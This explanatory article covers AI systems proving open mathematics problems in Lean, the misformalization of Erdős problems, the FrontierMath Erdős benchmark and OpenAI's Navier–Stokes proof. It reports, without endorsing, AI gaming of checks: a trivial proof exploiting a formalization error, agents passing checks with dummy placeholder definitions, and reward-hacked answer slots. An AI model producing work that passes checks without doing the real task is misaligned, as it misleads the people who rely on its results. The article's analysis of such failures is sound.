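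When 1 is allowed, the proof takes only a few lines. The available powers are listed in increasing order, so the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. By a known result called Brown's criterion, if each term is at most 1 more than the sum of all the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once. For any term x, the powers of each base d that are less than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so summing over all the bases gives at least x − 1, and the criterion holds. Without the 1s, the list begins with 3, so the criterion fails at the first term and no sum gives 1 or 2.

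Erdős published both versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, and the easier one is in two problem collections he wrote alone in 1997, where, in Tao's words, he "omitted a key hypothesis". Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, speculated that Erdős had meant to state the harder problem and miswrote it.

Lean couldn't have revealed any of this, because the proof was valid and the statement was a reasonable translation of the catalogue's wording. People found the difference by going back to the sources. Less than an hour after the forum post, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy", and asked whether the literature already contained a solution. Bloom replied in Nguyễn's thread the same day. He accepted the proof as a correct solution to a problem that Erdős had posed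 in at least one source, but said that this was the easier version, about as hard as a competition problem. The proof did not appear to resolve the version in the original paper. Bloom added that he hadn't tried to solve the problem himself before posting it on the site, and he doubted that many other people had.

The public claims were less careful. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) quotes Vlad Tenev, a co-founder of Harmonic, as saying that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute". It also quotes Alexeev's more modest statement that he believed the Lean version was faithful to a strengthening of the conjecture as stated on the website. His defence is sound because the fault lay in the English wording, as it did with the ambiguous "density" in the problems AlphaProof Nexus attempted.

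Later, the mathematician John Baez quoted Harmonic's news page as saying that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems, which had been unsolved for decades". By his count, this referred to three problems, including problem 480. The claim is wrong for problem 480, because Aristotle had found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalization. For problem 124, the claim is literally true but exaggerates the achievement.

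### Problem 728 and what "autonomously" meant

In January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together solved problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as "fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". Tao described it as solved "more or less autonomously".

The problem is how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. Without further conditions, the gap can be as large as one likes, because if b = n, the gap is a and the two products are identical. That makes the question trivial, so people on the catalogue's forum had to work out which question Erdős and his co-authors had meant. The final theorem excludes such cases by requiring a and b to be between εn and (1 − ε)n, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. Under that condition, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely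 many examples in which the gap is between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

The proof chooses n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. It must then show that one binomial coefficient, "m + k choose k", divides another, "2m choose m". This can be checked one prime p at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of p in "2m choose m" is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 3 and p = 2, the sum 11 + 11 = 110 has two carries, and "6 choose 3" is 20, which is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries for every prime up to 2k, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Larger primes never prevent the divisibility. Counting the values of m between M and 2M that fail either condition shows that, for large M, some m satisfies both.

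GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the informal argument, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. Kevin Barreto operated both systems. After GPT-5.2 Pro's first answer, he asked whether the constant in front of the logarithm could be arbitrarily large. The model identified a useful factor, k!, that its argument had discarded, and repaired the proof without a hint. People decided what the problem meant, passed material from one system to the other and asked for the stronger result, but they didn't contribute the central argument.

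Afterwards, Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, a forum participant called KoishiChan searched the literature, and Sothanaphan translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. Sothanaphan notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Tao observed that the method gives much larger gaps than the theorem states, and Pomerance then extended his earlier work to reach similar results.

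Harmonic's staff can be more careful than its announcements. In a Hacker News discussion of the result, an employee wrote that there is "no doubt" about a proof once it is in Lean, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". The employee added that for announced results such as the olympiad, Harmonic writes the statements by hand and carefully inspects the proofs to make sure they capture the spirit of the problem. This is sensible, but it means that confidence in the results still depends partly on human checking.

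### Problem 650: a gap found after the proof was finished

The best evidence for Harmonic's argument is a mistake that nobody had noticed. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (van Doorn, Li and Tang, 2026) solved problem 650. The problem concerns m positive whole numbers, the largest of which is L, and any open interval of length 2L. The aim is to pair as many of the numbers as possible with multiples of themselves inside the interval, without using any multiple twice. For 100 numbers, earlier bounds guaranteed at least 10 pairs and showed that no more than 20 could be guaranteed. The paper proves that the number of pairs that can be guaranteed is exactly 20, and in general the smaller of m and 2√m rounded up.

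GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the strategy. To show that enough multiples are available, the proof splits the interval in half and assigns to each number a pair of its multiples, one from each half. If no two numbers get the same pair, then s numbers need s different pairs. With u multiples in one half and v in the other, there are at most uv pairs, so uv is at least s, and u + v is therefore at least 2√s.

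In one special case the model's rule could give two numbers the same pair, which broke the argument. The three authors noticed this only after they had given the draft to Aristotle and it had returned a complete Lean proof. They were confused, because a broken argument shouldn't yield a complete formal proof. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked. The published paper uses Aristotle's rule.

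The theorem therefore held even while its authors were wrong about why it was true. They still had to read the proof to understand it, and their rewriting shortened the original proofs by about half. *A counterexample to a conjecture of Sárközy on sums and products* (2026), from the same month, also has Lean proofs by Aristotle for its four main statements. This use of the system suits Harmonic's argument well, because mathematicians who have written a theorem themselves know what they meant and can compare a short Lean statement with it.

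### What the Lean community asks for

In December 2025, Jason Rute argued that the Lean community wasn't ready for people to announce solutions to famous problems using AI-generated Lean files. These people may be strangers, and may not understand the files. He said the community had no clear notion of a correct Lean proof when its author might be a crank or an AI model, and that outsiders had little guidance. Rute hadn't known about the community's existing checklist, *Did you prove it?*, but called it a good start.

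Rute proposed clear documentation of what the community expects, thorough testing of the comparator tool, and challenge files for open problems. The challenge files would ideally import only from Mathlib, and Rute noted that their statements could be wrong too. A proof might occasionally assume a published result that is too hard to formalize, but Rute warned that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

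Another participant, Elliot Glazer, wanted each open problem in a single file that people could paste into Lean's online editor, so that both sides of a dispute would see the same error messages. Joseph Myers pointed out that Mathlib still lacked many definitions needed to state open problems, so Formal Conjectures carried more than 4,000 lines of supporting code. Timothy Chow thought that well-known problems were manageable, but that an ordinary referee would find it much harder to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an unfamiliar lemma in a preprint, even if the author was honest and helpful.

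Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on problem 124 a month earlier, wanted the checklist to name misformalization, which he considered the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. He also admitted that he had unknowingly posted proofs that used `native_decide`. The forum proposals are not binding, but together with Buzzard's two questions about problem 124 they make a reasonable standard. Under it, a claimant would first settle the statement, then have someone who knows the problem confirm it, search the literature, and only then rely on the Lean check.

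In the thread on problem 124, Myers had also suggested that AI developers run their systems on everything in Formal Conjectures as of a given date and report all the successes, failures and faulty statements. Google DeepMind's run on 353 Erdős problems, about two months later, came close to this.

### Two papers that Aristotle didn't finish

Formalizing a whole research paper takes more than proving one theorem, because hundreds of definitions and lemmas have to fit together. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Aristotle on two recent papers about Erdős problems, giving it each paper's source text and the statements to prove. On the first paper, about irrational sums, Aristotle worked for 40 hours and produced 751 lines with two `sorry` gaps, both at the hardest steps. On problem 1196 from the second paper, it ran four times over 24 hours and produced a 24-line file whose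 only theorem had `sorry` in place of a proof.

LeanMarathon, the researchers' own system, completed both papers. It divides the work among several agents that run on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One drafts a skeleton of definitions and lemmas, a second compares the formal targets with the intended theorems, a group of workers proves individual lemmas, and another repairs faults in the skeleton. In three runs it proved all seven target theorems without `sorry`, along with the lemmas they needed. The runs cost about $257, $189 and $624 at OpenAI's prices.

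The result shows that the version of Aristotle available to Zhang and colleagues couldn't finish these papers on its own, but it is weak evidence about how the two approaches compare in general. It is a single comparison, run by the developers of the winning system. An earlier version of LeanMarathon also failed on the first paper, leaving 26 gaps after about twelve days. The researchers redesigned it after studying that failure, while Aristotle had no comparable redesign.

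Aristotle's failures were at least easy to see, since `sorry` marked each gap and Aristotle described the missing steps in its own summary.

In LeanMarathon's successful runs, the statements needed a lot of work. Lean gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, much as it gives 0 for 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. The first formal version of problem 1196 put an upper bound on an infinite sum, so the bound held even if the series diverged. The system then added the assumption that the series converges, which mathematicians reading the paper would have taken for granted. It also found and repaired a real gap in the first paper's published proof, which used a lower bound at a point where it hadn't been established.

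When Zhang and colleagues tried a third target, OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, the failure was less visible. The argument needs algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks, and LeanMarathon doesn't allow its agents to assume missing results as axioms. The agents instead represented a number field, one of the central objects in the proof, by a dummy record and settled the key step with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed all the system's automatic checks. The run stalled only because later steps in the geometry needed an actual number field. Searching that part of the file for `sorry` or an unusual axiom wouldn't have exposed the problem. A reader would have had to check whether the file defined a number field correctly.

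## Collections of open problems that accept only Lean proofs

For most of the results so far, a company or an individual mathematician chose the problem and then announced the success. DeepMind's run on 353 Erdős problems was an exception, because DeepMind reported the failures too. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that gives every model the same budget and the same 68 conjectures, all of which were open that August. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch, and Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, describe the design and the first results in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

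### Why Epoch asks for proofs

Open problems have no answer key, so a benchmark needs another way to grade solutions. Epoch AI already had a collection of open problems, and according to its *About FrontierMath*, a problem qualifies only if a computer can verify the solution. This works well when the task is to find an object, such as a graph with certain properties, because a program can test any graph that a model submits.

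Adamczewski and Bloom see several weaknesses in this approach. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. Some tests provide only evidence. For example, the HorizonMath benchmark accepts a formula if it matches a reference value to high precision, but its developers regard such formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. Epoch's earlier collection also needs a separate checking program for each problem, and in July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Finally, no submission can succeed if the object doesn't exist, and Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in that collection are unsolvable.

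Lean can check the proofs for every problem in a collection, and a false conjecture is still a fair task because a model can prove its negation. However, the method only works for conjectures that can be stated using Mathlib's definitions or a few short additions. A model may also find a correct argument but use up its budget proving standard theorems that Mathlib lacks, so the scores may understate its mathematical ability. Models get no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer.

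The other option is to have people grade the proofs. In the second round of the First Proof project, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions written in ordinary language. They could judge novelty and ask for minor revisions, which Lean can't do, but the organisers must repeat the review for every new system.

### Who checked the 68 statements

Bloom picked problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. He had previously criticised the use of his catalogue as a benchmark, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty.

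Epoch took 50 of the 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, the open-source repository that DeepMind had used. Where the repository had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. The choice of version affects how many problems count as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four catalogue problems as unambiguously settled by the nine statements that AlphaProof Nexus resolved. The repository had no statements for 17 other problems, so Epoch had an AI pipeline write 18 statements, and Bloom compared each with the original problem.

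Few people are better placed to make that comparison, but it covered only the 18 new statements. For the 50 borrowed ones, Adamczewski and Bloom describe choosing between versions but don't mention a new review, so confidence in those statements depends mainly on the repository's own checks.

Every submission must pass comparator. Adamczewski and Bloom list the kernel, comparator and its sandbox as the things users must still trust. Users must also trust the 68 statements, because the benchmark will record an open problem as solved if a model proves a faulty version of it.

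Epoch hasn't said what it would do in that case, either in the paper's account of its methods or on the benchmark's website, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It could withdraw the problem, as it did with the two in its earlier collection. Someone would probably notice a fault in a solved problem, since the statements are public and Bloom has to follow the solutions to write his informal explanations of them. A fault in an unsolved problem could go unnoticed for much longer. If a mistranslation makes a conjecture harder, models keep failing to prove it, and there is no proof in which a reader could spot the fault.

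### Two solved in the official run, 17 in all

In the official run, five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra also disproved problem 1 during that run, but the result didn't count. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered its spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the real ones. At the real prices the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit.

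Problem 1, from 1931, when Erdős was 18, is probably the oldest open problem he posed. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. Powers of 2 have this property, so for n = 4 the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, with N = 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, with a smaller N of 7. Erdős asked whether N must be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it need not be, because however small the multiple, some set of this kind has all its numbers below it.

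Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, often with more money or a different set-up. Including these, Astra resolved five of the conjectures:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets with distinct subset sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are almost bipartite | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
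| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates in extremal graph theory | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's two results cost roughly $20,000 in the official run, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. The successes are informative because these failures are reported too, and an ordinary announcement would have left the failures out.

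Readers learn little about what a proof contains from Lean's verdict. For problem 74, the formal theorem states only that a certain slowly growing function exists. The argument seems to work for an explicit function, log n / log log n, which mathematicians would much rather know. For problem 1, the proof shows that suitable sets exist without showing how large they have to be. Bloom found that argument more natural after recasting it in terms of lattices. He and Adamczewski consider all five proofs correct but not yet properly "digested".

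By 29 October 2026, when Epoch AI last updated its list, the number of solved problems had risen to 17. Epoch lists its official runs, its other attempts and outside solutions separately. Astra's attempts in the paper account for five of the 17, two of them within the official limits. The other 12 came from outside solvers or later Epoch runs, and Epoch credits OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs with solving many of the problems at once. Epoch counts any problem that has been solved, with or without AI, and mentions no requirement that outsiders submit a Lean proof, so the total of 17 is not a benchmark score of 25%.

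### The same format on easier conjectures

Adamczewski had already tried prove-or-disprove grading in *OEIS Open*, using the 492 conjectures about number sequences that a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean for DeepMind. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. On a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200, the scores ranged from 29% to 44%. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, but access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not change it.

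Claude Fable 5 scored highest on that subset, at 44%, and later scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős with a larger budget. Most of the sequence conjectures had probably received little attention. The prolific mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence has no links or references. A high success rate on open problems therefore means little unless we know how hard people had tried to solve them.

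Adamczewski used the translated statements without checking them further. He thinks it likely that some are wrong and that the wrong ones are easier to resolve. DeepMind's researchers had manually reviewed the 44 that their system resolved, so the counts of 147 and 44 are not quite comparable.

Some faults in the Lean statements turned up by accident. *OEIS Open* used SafeVerify to check submissions, and Adamczewski then rechecked the Claude Opus 4.8 proofs with comparator. Comparator rejected the model's solutions to five conjectures, whose Lean statements all had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, so the total became 144. Comparing the checkers' results can expose only defects that they treat differently, which excludes mistranslations.

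### How often reviewed statements are wrong

Formal Conjectures, the source of most of Epoch's statements, held 3,604 formalized statements on 2 October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The ratio of these numbers, 14%, isn't an error rate, because the fixes were counted over the life of the project and the statements on a single day. One statement may also need several fixes, and one fix may correct several statements. The share of statements that are wrong today might be far below 14%, since these faults have been fixed, or in principle above it, since the count excludes faults nobody has found yet.

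*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,559 statements and 291 fixed misformalizations, equivalent to about 4% of that total. This rate depends heavily on what is counted, because the total includes thousands of tests and other supporting results.

Their breakdown of the 291 separates faults in the translation, details that the English leaves unsaid, and mistakes in the source itself. More than four-fifths of the faults were errors in translating English that was accurate and explicit. The ambiguous "density" and the two versions of Erdős problem 124, where the English was to blame, are therefore not typical.

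The English statement of Problem 978 originally left out some necessary conditions. The problem asks, roughly, whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. For some polynomials, every value is divisible by the same such power, so the answer is trivially no. A human reader would assume that Erdős didn't mean those polynomials. After several attempts to state the problem in Lean, the catalogue's wording gained conditions that exclude this and other cases.

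Browning and colleagues provide a better measurement because they checked every statement in a fixed set the same way. They formalized the main theorems of 50 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top pure mathematics journal. They wrote the statements by hand over ten months, and their team, including mathematicians with Lean experience, reviewed each one in depth. They then had AI models audit every file, first Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again.

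The audits found mistakes in the formalization of 11 of the 50 papers. For 7 more, the Lean statement matched the paper, but the paper's theorem was false because it left out an assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive probability by an expression that contains log ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ = 1 because the logarithm is zero, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. The audits found no mathematically significant problems in the remaining 32 papers.

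So at least 22% of these statements were wrong even after careful work by specialists, and the audits may have missed others. The figure doesn't transfer directly to FrontierMath Erdős, because modern research papers use more elaborate definitions than most Erdős problems. However, 36 of the 50 theorems were in the easiest category to state. Browning and colleagues corrected the mistakes before release and know of none since. By 2 October, outside teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50. Those proofs show that the 40 statements are true, but a true statement can still be weaker than the published theorem.

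Mistakes of this kind also survive in well-known, expert-written collections of competition problems. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, repaired about 15 errors in miniF2F, whose test set has 244 problems, and about 20 in FIMO, which has 149.

### Problems that ask for an answer

A prove-or-disprove format avoids a difficulty that came up with olympiad problems. If a theorem leaves a slot for the answer, Lean will accept an answer that merely restates the question. Yes-or-no questions have the same loophole if a model may fill in one side of an equivalence, because it can put the conjecture itself there and then has to prove only that the conjecture is equivalent to itself.

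Firsching and colleagues used to write such questions with an answer slot. They now state the conjecture directly, mainly to suit external checkers, and this also closes the loophole. Epoch had to rewrite the Hadwiger–Nelson problem because of the same loophole. The problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. Epoch replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number, so a proof of any one would also settle the other two.

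Many collections write the correct answer into the theorem instead of leaving a slot for it. This makes the problem easier, sometimes much easier, and can also weaken what has to be proved. Liu and colleagues describe a 1962 olympiad problem that asks for all solutions of an inequality. The miniF2F version required a proof only that every solution lies in certain ranges, not that every number in those ranges is a solution, so a prover could skip half the problem. Liu and colleagues rewrote the theorem so that the system must find the set of solutions itself.

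Leaving the answer slot open also creates a risk in training, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs can learn to fill the slot by restating the question. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, prevent this by letting their prover propose new answers only when they are whole numbers or finite decimals. This rule works for school-level problems with numerical answers, but it wouldn't help with a research problem whose answer is a formula or a set.

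The slot can also help find faulty statements. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement must be wrong. In an example from Lin and colleagues, 12 sweets are shared among children who get 4 each, and the problem is to find the number of children. The translation left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted 6 as well as the right answer, 3. This test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements written by smaller open models and 1.8% of those written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The true error rates are presumably higher, because many mistranslations still have just one provable answer.

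### Catching a faulty statement

Such faults arose during ordinary work on a statistics project. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) built a Lean library of about 30,000 lines for statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model trained on a sample will do on new data. The researchers planned the proofs, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, wrote most of the Lean. Three false statements remained after the AI had judged its own work over several rounds.

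- The first was a bound that depended on how quickly the number of balls needed to cover a set grows when their radius is halved. The hypotheses guaranteed only that the number is finite for each radius, so the growth could be arbitrarily fast.
- The second claimed that at least one of two conditions always holds. For some values of the parameters, neither does.
- The third used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. This works if the curve falls steadily from the rectangle's top corner, but this curve could rise above it.

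In all three cases the agent kept leaving a `sorry` in the proof and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person constructed a counterexample. Zhang, Lee and Liu call "a successful proof of a false statement" their most dangerous failure, but these three were milder. Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false statements, so the attempts only wasted time. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

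Zhang, Lee and Liu recommend that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. Only such a review can settle what the original author meant, and Browning and colleagues wrote to several authors for that reason. But human review is slow, and the 11 faulty *Annals* statements had all passed it. Formal Conjectures also requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution.

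Searching for counterexamples takes less work. Checking a few small cases will often show that an inequality is false, and Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 test statements that check whether its definitions behave as they should. The search can't detect a formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended problem, because such a statement has no counterexamples.

An AI audit can find both kinds of fault because the model compares the Lean file with the source. Several differences probably help explain why this worked on the *Annals* theorems while AI self-judgment failed in the statistics library. The *Annals* auditors were newer models that hadn't written the statements, had the published paper, and were told to look for subtle errors. People then reviewed every finding. Nobody has measured how many faults such an audit misses, so it makes sense as an addition to human review but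 not yet as a substitute.

The last remedy is to have a prover try to prove both the statement and its negation. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on Formal Conjectures this way, and Firsching and colleagues report that the results mainly reveal misformalizations. An unexpectedly easy proof often means that the statement is too weak, and an easy disproof often means that it is missing an assumption. This method will miss a faulty statement that is as hard to settle as the original conjecture.

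Astra proved the opposite of what the mathematicians who posed problem 74 expected. A surprising disproof like this can be a discovery or the result of mistranslating the problem into Lean, and someone who knows the problem has to read the Lean statement to find out which.

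## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its published manuscripts

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks, roughly, whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI published a written proof of about 165 pages together with a Lean formalization. Four weeks later it released 722 more manuscripts, many without a complete Lean proof.

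According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the project began on 1 September, when the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. It set its new model to work on all the open Clay problems. The model ran as many agents at once, organised in groups. Each agent could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages with others in its group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

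Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass promising ideas between groups. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already begun to release, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) thought this last step deserved more attention, because such work had been "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

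The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether OpenAI had trained on their Codex sessions and got no answer. According to the article, OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work but can't rule out that de-identified data from it improved its models.

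### A fluid that somebody pushes

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, and f is any force from outside, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Clay will accept a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What it claims |
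|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Space that repeats periodically | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Allowed, if smooth | For some start and some force, no smooth flow lasts forever |
| D | Space that repeats periodically | Allowed, if smooth | The same |

OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Navier–Stokes problem. In its example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. Within a finite time, the fluid's speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks.

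Clay's wording allows an external force in C, so a proof of C solves the problem as Clay posed it. Many people, however, associate the problem with a fluid under no external force. OpenAI's example doesn't cover that case, because its fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without a force. A and C could also both be true, since fluids might always stay smooth without a force and still break down under a carefully chosen one.

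On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a separate 79-page paper on the unforced equation. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the paper claims that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released. On 22 November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the paper.

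The difficulty in C is that the force must be smooth. Without that condition, anyone could choose a velocity that becomes infinite and define the force as whatever makes the equation balance. For example, in the much simpler equation x′ = −x + f, suppose we want x to be 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The force must then be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite, so the infinity in x comes from the force. With x′ = x² + f, the same x needs no force, because x′ and x² both equal 1/(1 − t)² and cancel. OpenAI describes a similar cancellation in its solution, where the individual terms of the Navier–Stokes equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

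### What to check in the Lean files

Anyone with a suitable computer can build OpenAI's project, search it for `sorry`, and ask Lean which axioms the final theorems use. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that a public Lean proof removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics. That is right about the deductions. The reader still has to compare the definitions in the theorem with Clay's text:

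| Item | What Clay's statement C requires | A mistake that would make the Lean theorem too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | Greater than zero | Allowing zero, which gives the Euler equations |
| Force | Smooth at all times, and fading quickly far away and after a long time | Requiring smoothness only until the flow breaks down |
| Smoothness of the solution | Velocity and pressure have derivatives of every order at all times | Adding a condition that ordinary smooth flows don't meet |
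| Energy | One finite limit that holds at all times | Setting a particular limit in advance |
| Solution | Any velocity and pressure that satisfy the equations and the conditions above | Ruling out only flows of one special shape |

The dangerous mistakes differ between the rows because C is a claim that no solution exists. OpenAI chooses the force, so a loose condition on it makes the theorem easier to prove. For solutions, a Lean definition that was too strict would make the theorem easier, because it would exclude flows that Clay would accept. If the definition were too loose, C would be false, because Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions always exist in a generalized sense that doesn't require smoothness.

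For the same reason, a proof of C has to show that the flow it exhibits is the only one with that start and force, at least until the breakdown. Otherwise, another flow with the same start and force might stay smooth forever, and C would fail for that example. OpenAI's paper has a lemma for this purpose.

Mathlib's conventions can also cause mistakes. Just as 2 − 3 is 0 for Lean's natural numbers, a function's derivative in Mathlib is 0 wherever it does not exist. Clay's text requires the force's derivatives to stay below certain bounds. A Lean definition that contained only those bounds could allow a force that is not smooth, because the missing derivatives would count as 0. The definition must also require the force to be smooth.

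OpenAI's repository includes challenge files for Comparator. According to Comparator's documentation, the tool can also recheck a proof with nanoda, a second kernel. A trusted person is supposed to write the challenge, but here the company making the claim supplied it. OpenAI credits the formalization to GPT-6 Astra and names nobody who compared the formal statement with Clay's wording.

A sceptical reader can use a statement of the problem that OpenAI didn't write. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, part of Formal Conjectures, states all four of Clay's alternatives in Lean. If someone proves in Lean that OpenAI's theorem implies DeepMind's version of alternative C, Lean's kernel will have checked most of the comparison. DeepMind's version would still need checking, because even reviewed statements of research mathematics are wrong often enough to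 justify it. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, another public collection, also covers Navier–Stokes. Its maintainers say that their statements of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem are incomplete and not yet valid targets, so even stating these problems in Lean can be difficult.

### The position in December 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called Clay's process for judging solutions "deliberately unhurried." According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians before Clay considers a prize. OpenAI says it won't claim the money. In early December, ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha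 mitte keegi* reported that Clay had not officially offered it.

Specialists mostly believe the result. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, was thrilled, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). His reaction carries some weight because he knows what the description's wording was meant to cover, but this early response was not a review of the Lean definitions. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians thought the proof technically correct but very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

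Another proof had been checked more thoroughly by December. On 20 November, the same day as his paper with Buckmaster, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof a day later. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and separate checkers then validated the proof, which is about 17 million lines long.

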